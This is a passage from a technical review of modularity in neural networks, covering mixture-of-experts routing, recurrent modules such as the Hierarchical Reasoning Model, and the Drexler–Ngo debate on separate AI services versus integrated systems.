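| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| 8 (6.25%) | 36.1% | 14.7% | 6.9% |

Keeping a quarter of the experts lowers the MMLU score by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowers it by about 3 points. The full model scores only 17.8 points above guessing, so these losses are about 8% and 16% of that margin. They are still far smaller than the standard model's losses.

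The groups also correspond to recognisable subjects. Wang, Bhagia and Min clustered tokens by their routing probabilities. In the standard model, the clusters corresponded to categories such as prepositions or definite articles, and each document's tokens were spread across many clusters. In EMO, the clusters corresponded to topics such as health or US politics, and most tokens in a document fell into the same one. The performance of random groups of experts quickly dropped to chance as the groups got smaller, so it matters which experts remain.

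For a full double dissociation, the experts chosen for mathematics should also do badly on history, and vice versa. A related result points that way. On well-defined subjects, groups of 32 or 8 EMO experts did as well as small models trained from scratch, or better, but they did worse on MMLU's catch-all category of miscellaneous subjects. A group that could do everything would not show this contrast.

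Adding the pools late in training also produced modularity, but less of it. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained the standard model on 1 trillion tokens without pools, then on a final 50 billion with them. With 32 experts, the resulting model scored 38.8% on MMLU, against 41.4% for EMO. So a developer could add some modularity to an existing model without training it again from scratch.

### Does the full model really match the standard one?

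Wang, Bhagia and Min say that EMO "matches standard MoE performance" when it uses all its experts. Their scores for the two models are close, but the standard model does better on four of the five tests. MC9 averages nine multiple-choice tests, and Gen5 averages five tests that require written answers.

| Test | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Difference | Difference at 130 billion tokens |
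|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC9 | 63.9 | 63.1 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Gen5 | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | −1.9 | −1.0 |

The average difference is about 1 point at 1 trillion tokens and 0.7 at 130 billion. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, especially with only one model of each kind at each length. But EMO scored lower on all five tests at both lengths, which makes it more likely that the pools do reduce performance slightly. The largest losses are on the written answers and on word problems, where EMO solved about 14% fewer problems than the standard model.

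The gap of about 1 point between EMO and the standard model might shrink with more work, since Wang, Bhagia and Min tuned the strength of the balancing loss for the standard model and used the same value for EMO. Both models are weak by current standards, and nobody knows whether the gap would grow or shrink in a much larger one. The gap conflicts with the idea that modularity doesn't reduce performance. It doesn't conflict with the results of Qiu and colleagues, because they gained performance by lifting a restriction, while EMO adds one.

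Whether a 1-point loss is acceptable depends on how someone will use the model. Based on the reported sizes, the experts that share an index across layers together have roughly 0.11 billion parameters. A version with 32 experts per layer would then have about 3.6 billion parameters and take up about 7 gigabytes instead of 28. For someone who wants to run a coding assistant on a small computer, that reduction matters far more than 1 point.

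A company that serves a general chatbot from a data centre would gain little from a modular model. Its users ask about everything, so it needs all the experts in memory anyway, and many users share the cost of storing them. The model would also score slightly lower, and it might run less efficiently, because if demand shifted toward one subject, the devices with experts on that subject would be overloaded. The company that trains the model would therefore accept these drawbacks mostly for the benefit of people with narrow tasks and little computer memory.

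The need to save memory doesn't have to lead to modules, either. Zhou and colleagues pruned the least important neurons across all the experts while protecting those that mattered for particular subjects. With 75% of the neurons left, six models kept 91–98% of their original performance on average. With half left, the models needed 36–43% less GPU memory. This pruning makes a general-purpose model smaller without changing its training, although it saves less memory than keeping only an eighth of EMO's experts.

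Modular experts might have benefits that test scores don't capture. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that a developer could switch off experts for gambling or adult content in a product for children, or restrict access to risky biomedical knowledge. EMO's results so far don't establish that this would work, because even if a group of experts is enough for a subject, the model may also store knowledge of it elsewhere.

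They also fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but less than the group had on its own. This suggests that the experts could be updated separately to some extent but were not fully independent of the rest of the model.

### Experts modelled on the brain

Developers can also decide in advance what each expert should do. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts, each corresponding to a network in the human brain. They then trained the model further on a curriculum (a planned sequence of training material) that taught each expert its role.

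The roles had real effects, since removing an expert substantially reduced performance. The model also matched or beat comparable baselines on tests that included GSM8K. AlKhamissi and colleagues then applied tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. The language test picked out units in the language expert, and the test for demanding reasoning mainly picked out the logic expert. The test for social reasoning did not pick out the social expert, which they attribute to the small number of test items.

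Han and colleagues, who studied models without an assigned division of labour, also had their weakest evidence for social reasoning. Together, the two results may mean that social reasoning is less separate in language models than in brains, or only that it is harder to test. Either way, AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the four roles themselves and trained the experts to fill them. Their model shows that an assigned division of labour can be compatible with good performance, but not that pressure for performance would have produced it.

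### Routing in current open models

The models in these studies divide their layers in different ways:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts used per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 |

OLMoE's developers balanced the load within small batches, while Qwen3's developers used the large-batch method. A shared expert is meant to handle common work such as grammar so that the others can specialise. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts, but Wang, Xu and colleagues found a standing committee in it too.

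The largest open models are much bigger than these. DeepSeek-V3 has hundreds of experts per layer, and newer mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4 have trillions of parameters. Herbst and colleagues didn't study DeepSeek-V3 because they lacked the memory to run it. They expect their findings to hold for it because it uses a similarly small fraction of its experts for each token, and they found that single neurons had clearer meanings in models that used a smaller fraction.

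That trend is weaker evidence than it seems. For each concept, the search covered every expert in every layer to find the neurons that predicted it best, so a model with more experts had more chances of a good match. Having more experts per layer does increase the storage taken up by experts that a narrow task never needs, which strengthens the case for training experts in separable groups.

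## Do recurrent connections separate functions or blend them?

Recurrent connections can both separate functions and blend them. A mixture-of-experts layer processes different tokens with different weights, but a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so it can apply one routine wherever that routine is needed, much as a program calls a function. However, every step reads and writes a shared state, so what one function leaves there can disturb the others. Some designers have added constraints to keep functions apart. Their networks often perform better under new conditions, though there is less evidence that the parts do separate jobs. In a well-known model with two built-in recurrent modules, the division seems to have contributed little to performance.

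### The same weights at every step

A recurrent network keeps a state $h$, a list of numbers that it updates at every step:

$$h_t = \phi(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $\phi$ is a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, and training sets $W$, $U$ and $b$. Written out over three steps, the rule becomes

$$h_3 = \phi\Big(W\,\phi\big(W\,\phi(Wh_0 + Ux_1 + b) + Ux_2 + b\big) + Ux_3 + b\Big).$$

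This is an ordinary network with three layers, except that the layers must be identical and each receives a new input.

A recurrent network can add two long numbers by using the same routine for every column of digits. It receives one column at each step, and its state holds the carry. An ordinary feedforward network would have to learn a separate copy of the routine for each column, and it would have no copy for the extra columns in a number longer than any it saw in training.

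Sharing weights also means that a training update to correct an error at one step changes the computation at every step. For example, if a single linear unit follows $h_t = wh_{t-1}$, then $h_3 = w^3h_0$, and the slope of $h_3$ with respect to $w$ is $3w^2h_0$. Each of the three uses of $w$ contributes $w^2h_0$ to that slope.

The shared state has the opposite effect. Suppose two linear units should each remember a different number, but a weight of 0.1 connects them in both directions:

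$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the state starts at (1, 0) and no input arrives, it is (0.9, 0.1) after one step, (0.76, 0.24) after three and (0.55, 0.45) after ten. The connection has little effect in a single pass, but ten repetitions nearly erase the difference between the two memories. Training can avoid this by giving each function its own subspace, as it did in some of the multitask networks that Saha and colleagues examined, but the update rule does not require it.

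### Updating only some of the parts

Modular solutions are rare in recurrent networks too. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues calculated in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) that if a state consists of $k$ equal parts that track unrelated processes, training would have to set $(k-1)/k$ of the weights to exactly zero, or 83% with six parts.

Their alternative is to build in several small recurrent modules and update only a few at each step. Each module compares its state with the current input and produces a score $s$. It also compares its state with a row of zeros, which always scores 0. With a single input element, the softmax gives the zeros a share of

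$$\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}.$$

Only the modules that give the zeros the smallest shares update their states. For three modules with scores of 2, −1 and 0.5, the shares are 0.12, 0.73 and 0.38, so if two modules may update, the first and third do. Each uses its own weights to update its state and then reads from the other modules, including the idle ones. The idle modules keep their states, which protects their memories from the gradual mixing in the two-unit example.

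The modules have separate weights but are trained on the same final error, and gradients pass back even through steps when a module was idle. Their separation therefore comes from the architecture and the competition, not from separate training.

In one test, networks had to read a short sequence, wait through blank inputs and then reproduce it. All of them learned to do this with 50 blank steps. With 200, the modular networks still made no errors, while an LSTM (a widely used recurrent network) failed badly. In another test, networks read handwritten digits pixel by pixel. Goyal and colleagues trained them on images of 14 × 14 pixels and tested them on larger ones:

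| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four updated per step | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five updated per step | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Six modules, all updated | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM with a state of the same size | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The best modular network was far ahead at 19 × 19, while the transformer was slightly better at 16 × 16, close to the training size. Competition alone doesn't explain the pattern, because updating five of the six modules was worse than updating all six. Each figure averages only three runs. As in Qian and colleagues' experiments, modules helped mainly with unfamiliar inputs. Atari games were a partial exception, because replacing an LSTM with these modules raised scores across a suite of games without any deliberate change of conditions, although an agent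 keeps meeting new situations as it improves.

Goyal and colleagues' evidence for specialisation is that different modules updated during the blank period than during the rest of the copying task. But Rossigneux and Haroun found in an image classifier that activity of this kind can make groups look more independent than they are. Goyal and colleagues also found that performance fell when they cut communication between the modules, so the modules depended on one another.

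### Excitatory and inhibitory units

In the brain, a neuron generally either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them. This is known as Dale's principle, and artificial networks usually ignore it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, built it into the recurrent weights:

$$W = \text{ReLU}(W_0)\,D$$

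The ReLU makes every entry of $W_0$ zero or positive, and $D$ gives each neuron a single sign for all its outgoing weights. Training can change the signs, but they settle early. The constraint doesn't group neurons into modules or assign them to tasks.

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained networks of 64 units on 20 short psychological tasks and measured how well the connections formed groups. The usual $Q$ assumes that links are positive and have no direction, so they used a signed version:

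$$Q_{\text{signed}} = \sum_g\left[\left(\frac{e_g^+}{m^+} - \frac{o_g^+\,i_g^+}{(m^+)^2}\right) - \left(\frac{e_g^-}{m^-} - \frac{o_g^-\,i_g^-}{(m^-)^2}\right)\right]$$

For each group $g$, $e_g$ is the total weight of the links inside the group, $o_g$ is the total weight of the links leaving its neurons, and $i_g$ is the total weight of the links arriving at them. The total weight of all links in the network is $m$, and the plus and minus signs mark excitatory and inhibitory links. The constrained network scored higher than an ordinary recurrent network and several earlier designs based on Dale's principle, with either of the two clustering methods used to choose the groups.

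However, a high score on this measure doesn't mean that the groups are independent, because two groups that suppress each other can score higher than two groups with no links between them. If two equal groups have all their excitation inside them and all their inhibition between them, the excitatory part of the formula gives 1 − ½ and the inhibitory part gives 0 − ½, so the score is ½ − (−½) = 1. If the groups instead have no links between them and each has its own internal excitation and inhibition, both parts give ½ and the score is 0.

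Wang, Yang and colleagues found that a network trained to choose the stronger of two signals had developed one group of neurons for each signal. Each group excited itself and inhibited the other. The groups have identifiable roles, but what each one does depends heavily on the other.

The constraint had little effect on accuracy over the 20 tasks. When both networks started from similar random weights, the constrained one scored 96.99% and the ordinary one 97.05%. The constraint helped when the networks learned four tasks one after another, two that required choosing the stronger signal and two that required choosing the weaker one. The ordinary network quickly forgot earlier tasks, while the constrained network retained more. An L1 penalty could make the ordinary network about as sparse but didn't make it as resistant to forgetting.

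Even this benefit doesn't seem to come from giving each task its own weights, because opposing tasks apparently shared weights in an orderly way. In the constrained network, learning to choose the weaker signal changed the weights in roughly the opposite direction to learning to choose the stronger one. When Wang, Yang and colleagues added the weight change between one such pair of tasks to a network trained to choose the stronger signal in another task, the network shifted toward choosing the weaker signal.

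### The modules of the Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that modules emerge in a language model during training, though nobody assigns them. The model is recurrent in two senses: it updates a stored state with every token, and all its layers use the same weights. With between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, it performed about as well as GPT-2-type transformers of the same size.

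Their explanation begins with a bottleneck. A version with 24 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, but signals between them must pass through a vector of only 256 numbers. Each neuron therefore receives a signal mixed with noise and uses a ReLU to ignore anything below a threshold. Suppose a message is active on a set $A$ of hidden connection points, a neuron listens to a set $B$, and the two sets share $C$. Under simplifying assumptions, the signal that reaches the neuron has a strength of about

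$$\varrho = \sqrt{\frac{|C|}{|A|}\cdot\frac{|C|}{|B|}},$$

while the noise is proportional to $\sqrt{\log n/d}$, where $n$ is the number of neurons and $d$ the width of the bottleneck. For this model the square root is about 0.2. If $A$ and $B$ have 100 members each and share 64, the signal is 0.64 and probably stands out. If they share 9, it is 0.09 and is likely to be lost. Messages therefore travel reliably only between neurons with many connections in common, which favours clusters. Qian and colleagues also found that noise could favour modules, but they had to add the noise, whereas here it comes from the architecture.

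To test the idea, Kosowski and colleagues multiplied two of the trained weight matrices to get the effective connection between every pair of neurons, then divided the result into 16 blocks. In each of five trained models, 12 of the blocks had the expected distribution, with a few large positive connections standing out from the noise. They then took one representative block of 8,192 neurons and kept only its strongest connections. Its $Q$ stayed high even when they kept more than a million of the 67 million connections, while $Q$ for random graphs and random matrices of the same kind fell quickly to zero.

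This is good evidence that one trained block has clustered connections, but the clusters may not do different jobs, as in Béna and Goodman's networks. Comparing the block with random baselines also doesn't show that recurrence caused the clustering. An ordinary transformer with the same bottleneck might cluster just as much, because the argument about noise doesn't depend on reusing weights.

### A slow module and a fast one

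The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) allows a more direct test, because its designers built in two recurrent modules and said what each was for. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took the idea from the brain, where some regions work on longer timescales than others. A slow module should plan, and a fast module should carry out detailed computations. If $z_H$ is the slow state, $z_L$ the fast state and $\tilde{x}$ the encoded puzzle, the fast module updates several times,

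$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\; z_H,\; \tilde{x}),$$

and then the slow module updates once:

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\; z_L).$$

In the released version, each module is a four-layer transformer. The fast module runs twice for every update of the slow one, and two such cycles form a segment. The model produces an answer from $z_H$ after each segment and can refine it over up to 16 segments. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary recurrent network settles too early and then stops making progress, whereas each update of the slow state gives the fast module a new problem to solve.

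The two modules share a training signal. The error passes from the answer to the last slow state, then to the last fast state, and then to the input. Training treats all earlier states as constants, and a stop-gradient separates each segment from the next. These restrictions limit how far back in time the error passes, but they don't separate the modules. They save memory but make the slope less accurate. For a linear unit that settles where $h = wh + x$, the true slope with respect to $w$ is $h/(1-w)$, but this method uses $h$, which is half the true value when $w = 0.5$.

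With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Wang, Li and colleagues compared this with the scores of two far larger language models from early 2025, o3-mini-high (34.5%) and Claude 3.7 (21.2%). They also reported nearly perfect results for HRM on hard Sudokus and mazes.

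A high score doesn't show that the division into two modules produced it. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, drew on an earlier analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, and compared the released HRM with four other networks of similar size on 500 Sudokus:

| Network | Parameters | Refines its answer repeatedly? | Two modules? | Sudokus solved |
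|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | Yes | Yes | Slightly under 51.4% |
| Recurrent transformer | 27 million | Yes | No | 51.4% |
| Universal Transformer | 28 million | Yes | No | 48.4% |
| Plain transformer | 27 million | No | No | 0.4% |
| GRU | 25 million | No | No | 0% |

The GRU is recurrent, but it processes the puzzle one cell at a time and never revises its answer. So the important factor is repeated refinement of the whole solution, which a single module can do as well as two. A single module may also need less computation, since in the published settings the recurrent transformer applies eight transformer layers in each segment and HRM applies 24.

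The recurrent transformer's tiny lead isn't evidence that it performs better, though, because the table gives each comparison network's best result from several points in training, and the recurrent transformer's other results ranged from 25% to 34%. Rodrigues and Kang also didn't retrain HRM. This much variation could hide a moderate advantage for the two-module design, but it can't account for the difference between 0.4% and about 50%.

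Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from *Less is More* (2025), simplified HRM's refinement procedure, and *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a successor with only 2 million parameters. In the 2026 paper's tests, HRM trained on ordinary 9 × 9 Sudokus solved 63.5% of puzzles of that size but none of the much easier 4 × 4 ones. Reusing weights at every step lets a network apply one routine many times, but that routine can still be limited to one size of puzzle.

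### What the two modules actually do

Two modules may do different jobs even if one module would perform as well. Rodrigues and Kang tested whether the modules did different jobs by setting each state to zero, freezing it, or replacing it with the state from another puzzle.

On Sudoku, the slow state seemed to hold the developing solution. Freezing it near the start lowered accuracy, the share of correct cells, by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. Replacing the slow state with one from a different Sudoku pushed the answer toward that puzzle's clues. Erasing the fast state at any one step lowered accuracy by at most one point, presumably because the network could rebuild it from the slow state and the input. Erasing either state at every step lowered accuracy by roughly 19 points, so the model needed both.

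An HRM trained separately on mazes divided the work differently between its fast and slow states. From the fourth step on, replacing the fast state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last step, when the model reads its answer from that state. The fast state therefore held much of the unfinished route, although it was designed for detailed computation guided by a plan.

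These results show that the two parts have different roles, though not the ones their names suggest. They are not evidence of a double dissociation between tasks, because each version of the model did only one kind of puzzle.

Rodrigues and Kang also looked for smaller parts within the states. A simple linear test could read facts such as broken Sudoku rules from them with about 90% accuracy, but removing the relevant directions did no more harm than removing random ones. Similarly, the 50 features ranked highest by a sparse autoencoder mattered no more than 50 chosen at random. The computation within each state therefore seems to be spread widely.

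### Loops and memories in language models

The Universal Transformer in the Sudoku comparison is a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. Geiping and colleagues scaled up this kind of hidden recurrence for language in 2025, and the Dragon Hatchling also reuses its layers. A loop that runs eight times does as much computation as eight sets of layers but has the parameters of only one.

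Looping removes one way of keeping functions apart. Early and late layers in an ordinary transformer can specialise because they have different weights, whereas a looped transformer uses the same neurons on every pass, so a change that helps one pass may harm a later one. The network can still perform different functions at different times if its state tracks how far the computation has got and different neurons respond at different stages. But all those neurons must then fit into one set of layers, and this limited space can either encourage or discourage modules.

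Recurrence along the text causes a different kind of blending. An ordinary attention stage keeps separate vectors for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Many recurrent layers instead add everything to a state of fixed size. In the form that the Dragon Hatchling uses, called linear attention, each stored item has a key $k$ and a value $v$, and a query $q$ retrieves

$$a = \sum_{\tau}(q\cdot k_\tau)\,v_\tau.$$

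If two items have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a query for the first returns $v_1 + 0.6v_2$. Every other stored item whose key isn't at right angles to the query adds a multiple of its value to the answer. Kosowski and colleagues estimate that with $n$ neurons such a memory can distinguish at least about $\sqrt{n}$ items, and up to about $n$ if the keys are only weakly related. For 32,768 neurons, the lower figure is around 180, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

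This gives a reason to expect a division of labour in hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers. The attention layers should handle exact retrieval, such as repeating a phone number from much earlier in the text, because they keep items separate, while the recurrent layers could track the gist. Removing the attention layers should then ruin retrieval but leave most other predictions intact. For a double dissociation, removing the recurrent layers would have to damage those other predictions and leave retrieval intact, which is less certain because attention can also summarise.

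### Reasoning in vectors and reasoning in text

A language model that writes out its reasoning is also recurrent, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but it passes on much less between steps than HRM does. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, one token carries at most 16 bits. When HRM works on a Sudoku, it passes on two states, each with 512 numbers for each of the 81 cells, or about 83,000 numbers in total.

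The steps are connected by more than the text. When a transformer processes a new token, each layer can also read vectors that it computed for earlier tokens. But results from the last layers can return to the first layers only as written tokens. Some models remove this restriction. Rodrigues and Kang describe Coconut, which feeds a language model's last hidden vector straight back in as its next input instead of choosing a word.

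Wang, Li and colleagues call written reasoning "a crutch", because one wrong step can derail it and it takes many tokens. Those are real drawbacks, and a developer who cares only about performance has a reason to prefer hidden states, which carry more information than text. But written text makes the steps easier to separate. A person can read a written step, correct it and let the model continue, or give the text to a different model. A hidden state works only in the network that learned to use it, and Rodrigues and Kang point out that hidden reasoning removes the most accessible record of what a model did.

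Passing text between steps doesn't guarantee that the steps are independent, because the same network writes and reads the text. Choosing a token isn't differentiable, so the final error can't pass back through that choice as it can through a vector. But a developer can still reward whole chains of reasoning for their final answers, which trains the writing and the reading together. The text can also be a request to an outside program, which the model's developer may never have trained.

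## Why might competition favour merging the parts, or keeping them separate?

Competition could push developers in either direction. Training the parts of an AI system together lets each one adapt to the others, which tends to improve performance on a fixed task. Parts trained separately are easier to reuse, replace and test. Which advantage matters more depends largely on how closely tasks are related and how often they change, and AI safety researchers have disagreed about both.

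### The case for separate services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that general AI ability doesn't have to reside in one system. It could come from a large collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translation or route planning, together with services that build new services. He expects developers to use end-to-end training inside each service. What he doubts is that they could train a single undifferentiated system to hold conversations, drive cars and do AI research, because it's unclear what inputs, outputs and objectives would teach it all of those skills well. His argument has four premises:

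1. Most tasks need little knowledge or information from most other tasks.
2. A component that has learned one job in depth can serve many tasks.
3. A system can cheaply find the right components for a new task.
4. Unused abilities cost resources, so developers who care about cost will leave them out.

If all four are true, developers will get broad ability more cheaply and reliably by combining focused components.

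Drexler cites the division of labour as evidence that tasks are mostly unrelated. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another, so different people can learn them at the same time. A black box that did all three would have to have the same divisions inside it, where nobody could see them.

But people may specialise only because they learn slowly and have limited brains, and a large network doesn't have the same limits. Researchers who move between fields sometimes make discoveries that specialists missed, which suggests that distant fields have more useful connections than the division of labour implies. In Han and colleagues' language models, the neurons for language and reasoning were largely separate but overlapped more than chance would predict, which offers some support to both sides. A more direct test would be to connect the inner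 layers of two networks that do different jobs and see whether training strengthens the connections.

Drexler also cites an early mixture-of-experts translation system whose experts came to specialise without anyone assigning them roles. Later research has found experts covering many unrelated topics, which weakens this evidence for his view.

The case for reuse is stronger. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, but a component trained on people in general could have learned from playgrounds that children do this. A system for theoretical physics could use a separate component that is good at mathematics. However, reuse doesn't require separate components, because one large network can also apply what it learned from playgrounds to roads.

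Drexler suggests matching tasks with services by representing both as vectors and choosing the service whose vector is most similar to the task's. If a task has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and two services have (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the similarities are 0.80 and 0.96, so the system picks the second service. This would be fast even with a huge number of services. Drexler cites a search method that finds the 100 nearest of over 10 million vectors in milliseconds. But coordinating services is harder than finding them, because a task that needs twenty services also needs something to work out how their results fit together.

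Some defenders of modularity argue more broadly that almost every complex intelligent system has modules, and that whatever causes this will also apply to AI. Companies, brains and software all have specialised parts. But *Going Places* (2025), a review of how animals and robots recognise places, finds that biological systems combine specialised modules with deeply integrated feedback loops. The causes of modularity may also not apply to AI. Every connection in a brain uses resources, and companies struggle to share information between departments, but ordinary training puts few such constraints on a neural network.

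### The case for integration

Several AI safety researchers replied to Drexler that separate services would come first but that integrated systems would gradually replace them. They claimed that for any particular task, an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services if it has enough computing power, data and model capacity. Their case can be put as follows:

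1. An integrated system can do anything a modular one can, and can also use connections that the modular design leaves out.
2. With enough computing power, data and capacity, training will find the useful connections.
3. Developers will have enough of all three for the tasks that matter.
4. Customers will choose the system that performs the task best.

The first premise assumes that the integrated system can have more connections than the modular one. If it can, an integrated system of the same width can always imitate the modular one, because training could set every unhelpful connection to zero. Two modules with 1,000 neurons each per layer have 2 million connections from one layer to the next, while a single network with 2,000 neurons per layer has 4 million. Limited to 2 million, the single network has to shrink to about 1,414 neurons per layer, and it can no longer always imitate the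 modular one. The practical question is which design does better with equal resources.

Training may also fail to find the useful connections or remove the harmful ones. A developer who already knows how a task divides can build that division into the network, avoiding the huge number of examples that Qian and colleagues estimated a network needs to discover it.

Training the parts together can make it harder to tell which one caused an error. Suppose an AI agent makes a good plan but formats a request to a search engine incorrectly. Training that uses only the final result penalises the plan along with the request. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes several projects that for this reason train only the planning part and leave the part that carries out the plan unchanged. According to the survey, this makes training more stable and requires fewer examples. Other projects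 train both parts together.

Supporters of integration point out that computer vision, language processing and robotics all improved greatly when developers replaced modular designs with end-to-end deep learning. Even *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026), which favours modular designs, concedes that large end-to-end models perform remarkably well. But developers usually replaced hand-written parts with learned ones at the same time as they merged them, so some of the improvement may have come from learning rather than from joint training. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare a jointly trained system with one whose learned parts are equally large but trained separately.

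Another argument is that people understand one another far better through intuition than through explicit psychological theories. This comparison has the same weakness. It shows that knowledge learned from experience can work better than knowledge written down, but intuition could itself depend on several modules.

Whether developers will have enough resources depends on the task. A company can buy more chips, but it can't quickly collect thousands of examples of a rare equipment failure. Customers may also care about more than performance on a fixed task. Supporters of integration concede that structured systems generalise better to unfamiliar conditions, as Goyal and colleagues' modular networks did. A customer whose conditions change often might reasonably choose a structured system even if it scores slightly lower on familiar cases.

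### Must people understand the interfaces?

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, makes a narrower objection. He has no quarrel with modules as such. He objects to a design in which people must specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the others:

1. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly into subtasks.
2. People don't understand thinking well enough to design the best divisions or representations.
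3. Drexler's services need known, specific jobs.

Systems that learn their own internal divisions should therefore outcompete his services.

Ngo gives writing his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression drew on much of what he knew and changed as he wrote. It's hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. But the example may show only that the two services would have to exchange a lot of information in both directions, so a narrow interface between them would hurt performance.

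His evidence that people design poor representations is that learned ones already outperformed hand-designed ones on fairly simple tasks in 2019. This is a good reason to let services communicate in learned vectors instead of lists that people can read. The services can still have known jobs, because a vision service can send a planning service vectors that nobody understands without changing what either service does.

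Drexler accepts this kind of opacity. He expects the algorithms and messages of services to be hard to understand, and wants developers to control what information goes into each service and what its training rewards. But his proposal requires each service to have a known job. As Ngo says, if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and a collection of services could be as dangerous as a single agent. So Drexler and Ngo disagree mainly about how much performance a system loses when people decide its division of labour.

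### One interface, two signals

A two-stage system shows how an interface can limit performance. The first stage receives two independent signals, $a$ and $b$, with mean 0 and variances of 9 and 1 respectively. The interface to the second stage can carry only one signal. In a scanned invoice, $a$ might be the shade of the paper, which varies a lot, and $b$ a decimal point, which changes only a few pixels.

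Suppose the developer trains the first stage separately to lose as little of its input as possible. The second stage's best guess for a missing signal is that signal's average, which gives an expected squared error equal to the signal's variance. The error in reconstructing the input is therefore 1 if the first stage sends $a$ and 9 if it sends $b$, so it learns to send $a$. If the final task is to report $b$, the final error is 1. Joint training passes this error back to the first stage, which then learns to send $b$, reducing the final error to 0.

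If the task later changes to reporting $a$ and the first stage stays as it is, the jointly trained system has an error of 9 and the separately trained one has an error of 0. Joint training did better on the original task, but it discarded information needed for the new one.

Joint training can avoid this if it includes both tasks from the start. Let $q$ be the share of uses that need $a$. The average errors are

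$$E_{\text{send } a} = 1-q, \qquad E_{\text{send } b} = 9q.$$

Sending $a$ is better whenever $q$ is above 0.1. Joint training on a mixture in which more than a tenth of the uses need $a$ would therefore produce the same interface as separate training:

| What the first stage learned from | Signal sent | Error if the task needs $b$ | Error if the task needs $a$ | Average error if half of the uses need each |
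|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own loss | $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final error on $b$ only | $b$ | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Final error on an even mixture | $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A wider interface would remove the difference, because it could carry both signals. So merging the parts is most attractive when the interface is narrow and the developer knows the task in advance. A company that supplies a component to customers with unknown tasks has more reason to preserve information in general. The supplier's advantage also depends on the cost of retraining, because a rival that can cheaply retrain its whole system for each new task soon brings its error back to 0.

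### Letting services correct one another

Developers can keep services as distinct parts with different jobs and still train them partly together. For example, a company might run a language model that supplies text representations to a spam filter, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation program, each of which could pass its error back to the language model. Drexler allows for this. He says that components can be distinct yet deeply integrated, and he suggests training services together with the systems that call on them so that their vectors match.

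Programs that share a component have to compromise. Suppose that raising one of the language model's weights slightly would increase the translation program's loss at a rate of 3 and decrease the spam filter's at a rate of 1. Their combined loss would rise at a rate of 2, so training lowers the weight and the spam filter gets worse. Each update can also change the vectors that every service receives, so their developers have to test them again. As the vectors adapt to the services, people may find them harder to interpret.

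Training the parts together is easiest within one company. Two companies would have to exchange detailed error signals, which could reveal information about their customers or models. The more competitors distrust each other, the more likely they are to keep a fixed interface and train their parts separately.

### General models and specialised copies

Drexler wrote before developers routinely built many products from one large general model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, argues that this practice changes the economics of his proposal. His report seemed to suggest that developers would train a new model for each task, which is wasteful if training is expensive. Developers can instead train one foundation model on broad data and adapt it to each task at little extra cost.

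In the essay's hypothetical example, automating any one task separately costs \$1 trillion, while a general model costs \$999 billion plus \$1 billion to adapt it to each task. For a single task, the two approaches cost the same. For 100 tasks, separate training costs \$100 trillion, while building and adapting one general model costs about \$1.1 trillion. The figures are invented, but they show why developers who need many services would share most of the training. Ngo had anticipated this when he objected that people use mostly the same mental faculties for different tasks, so combining services that need similar faculties might be more efficient.

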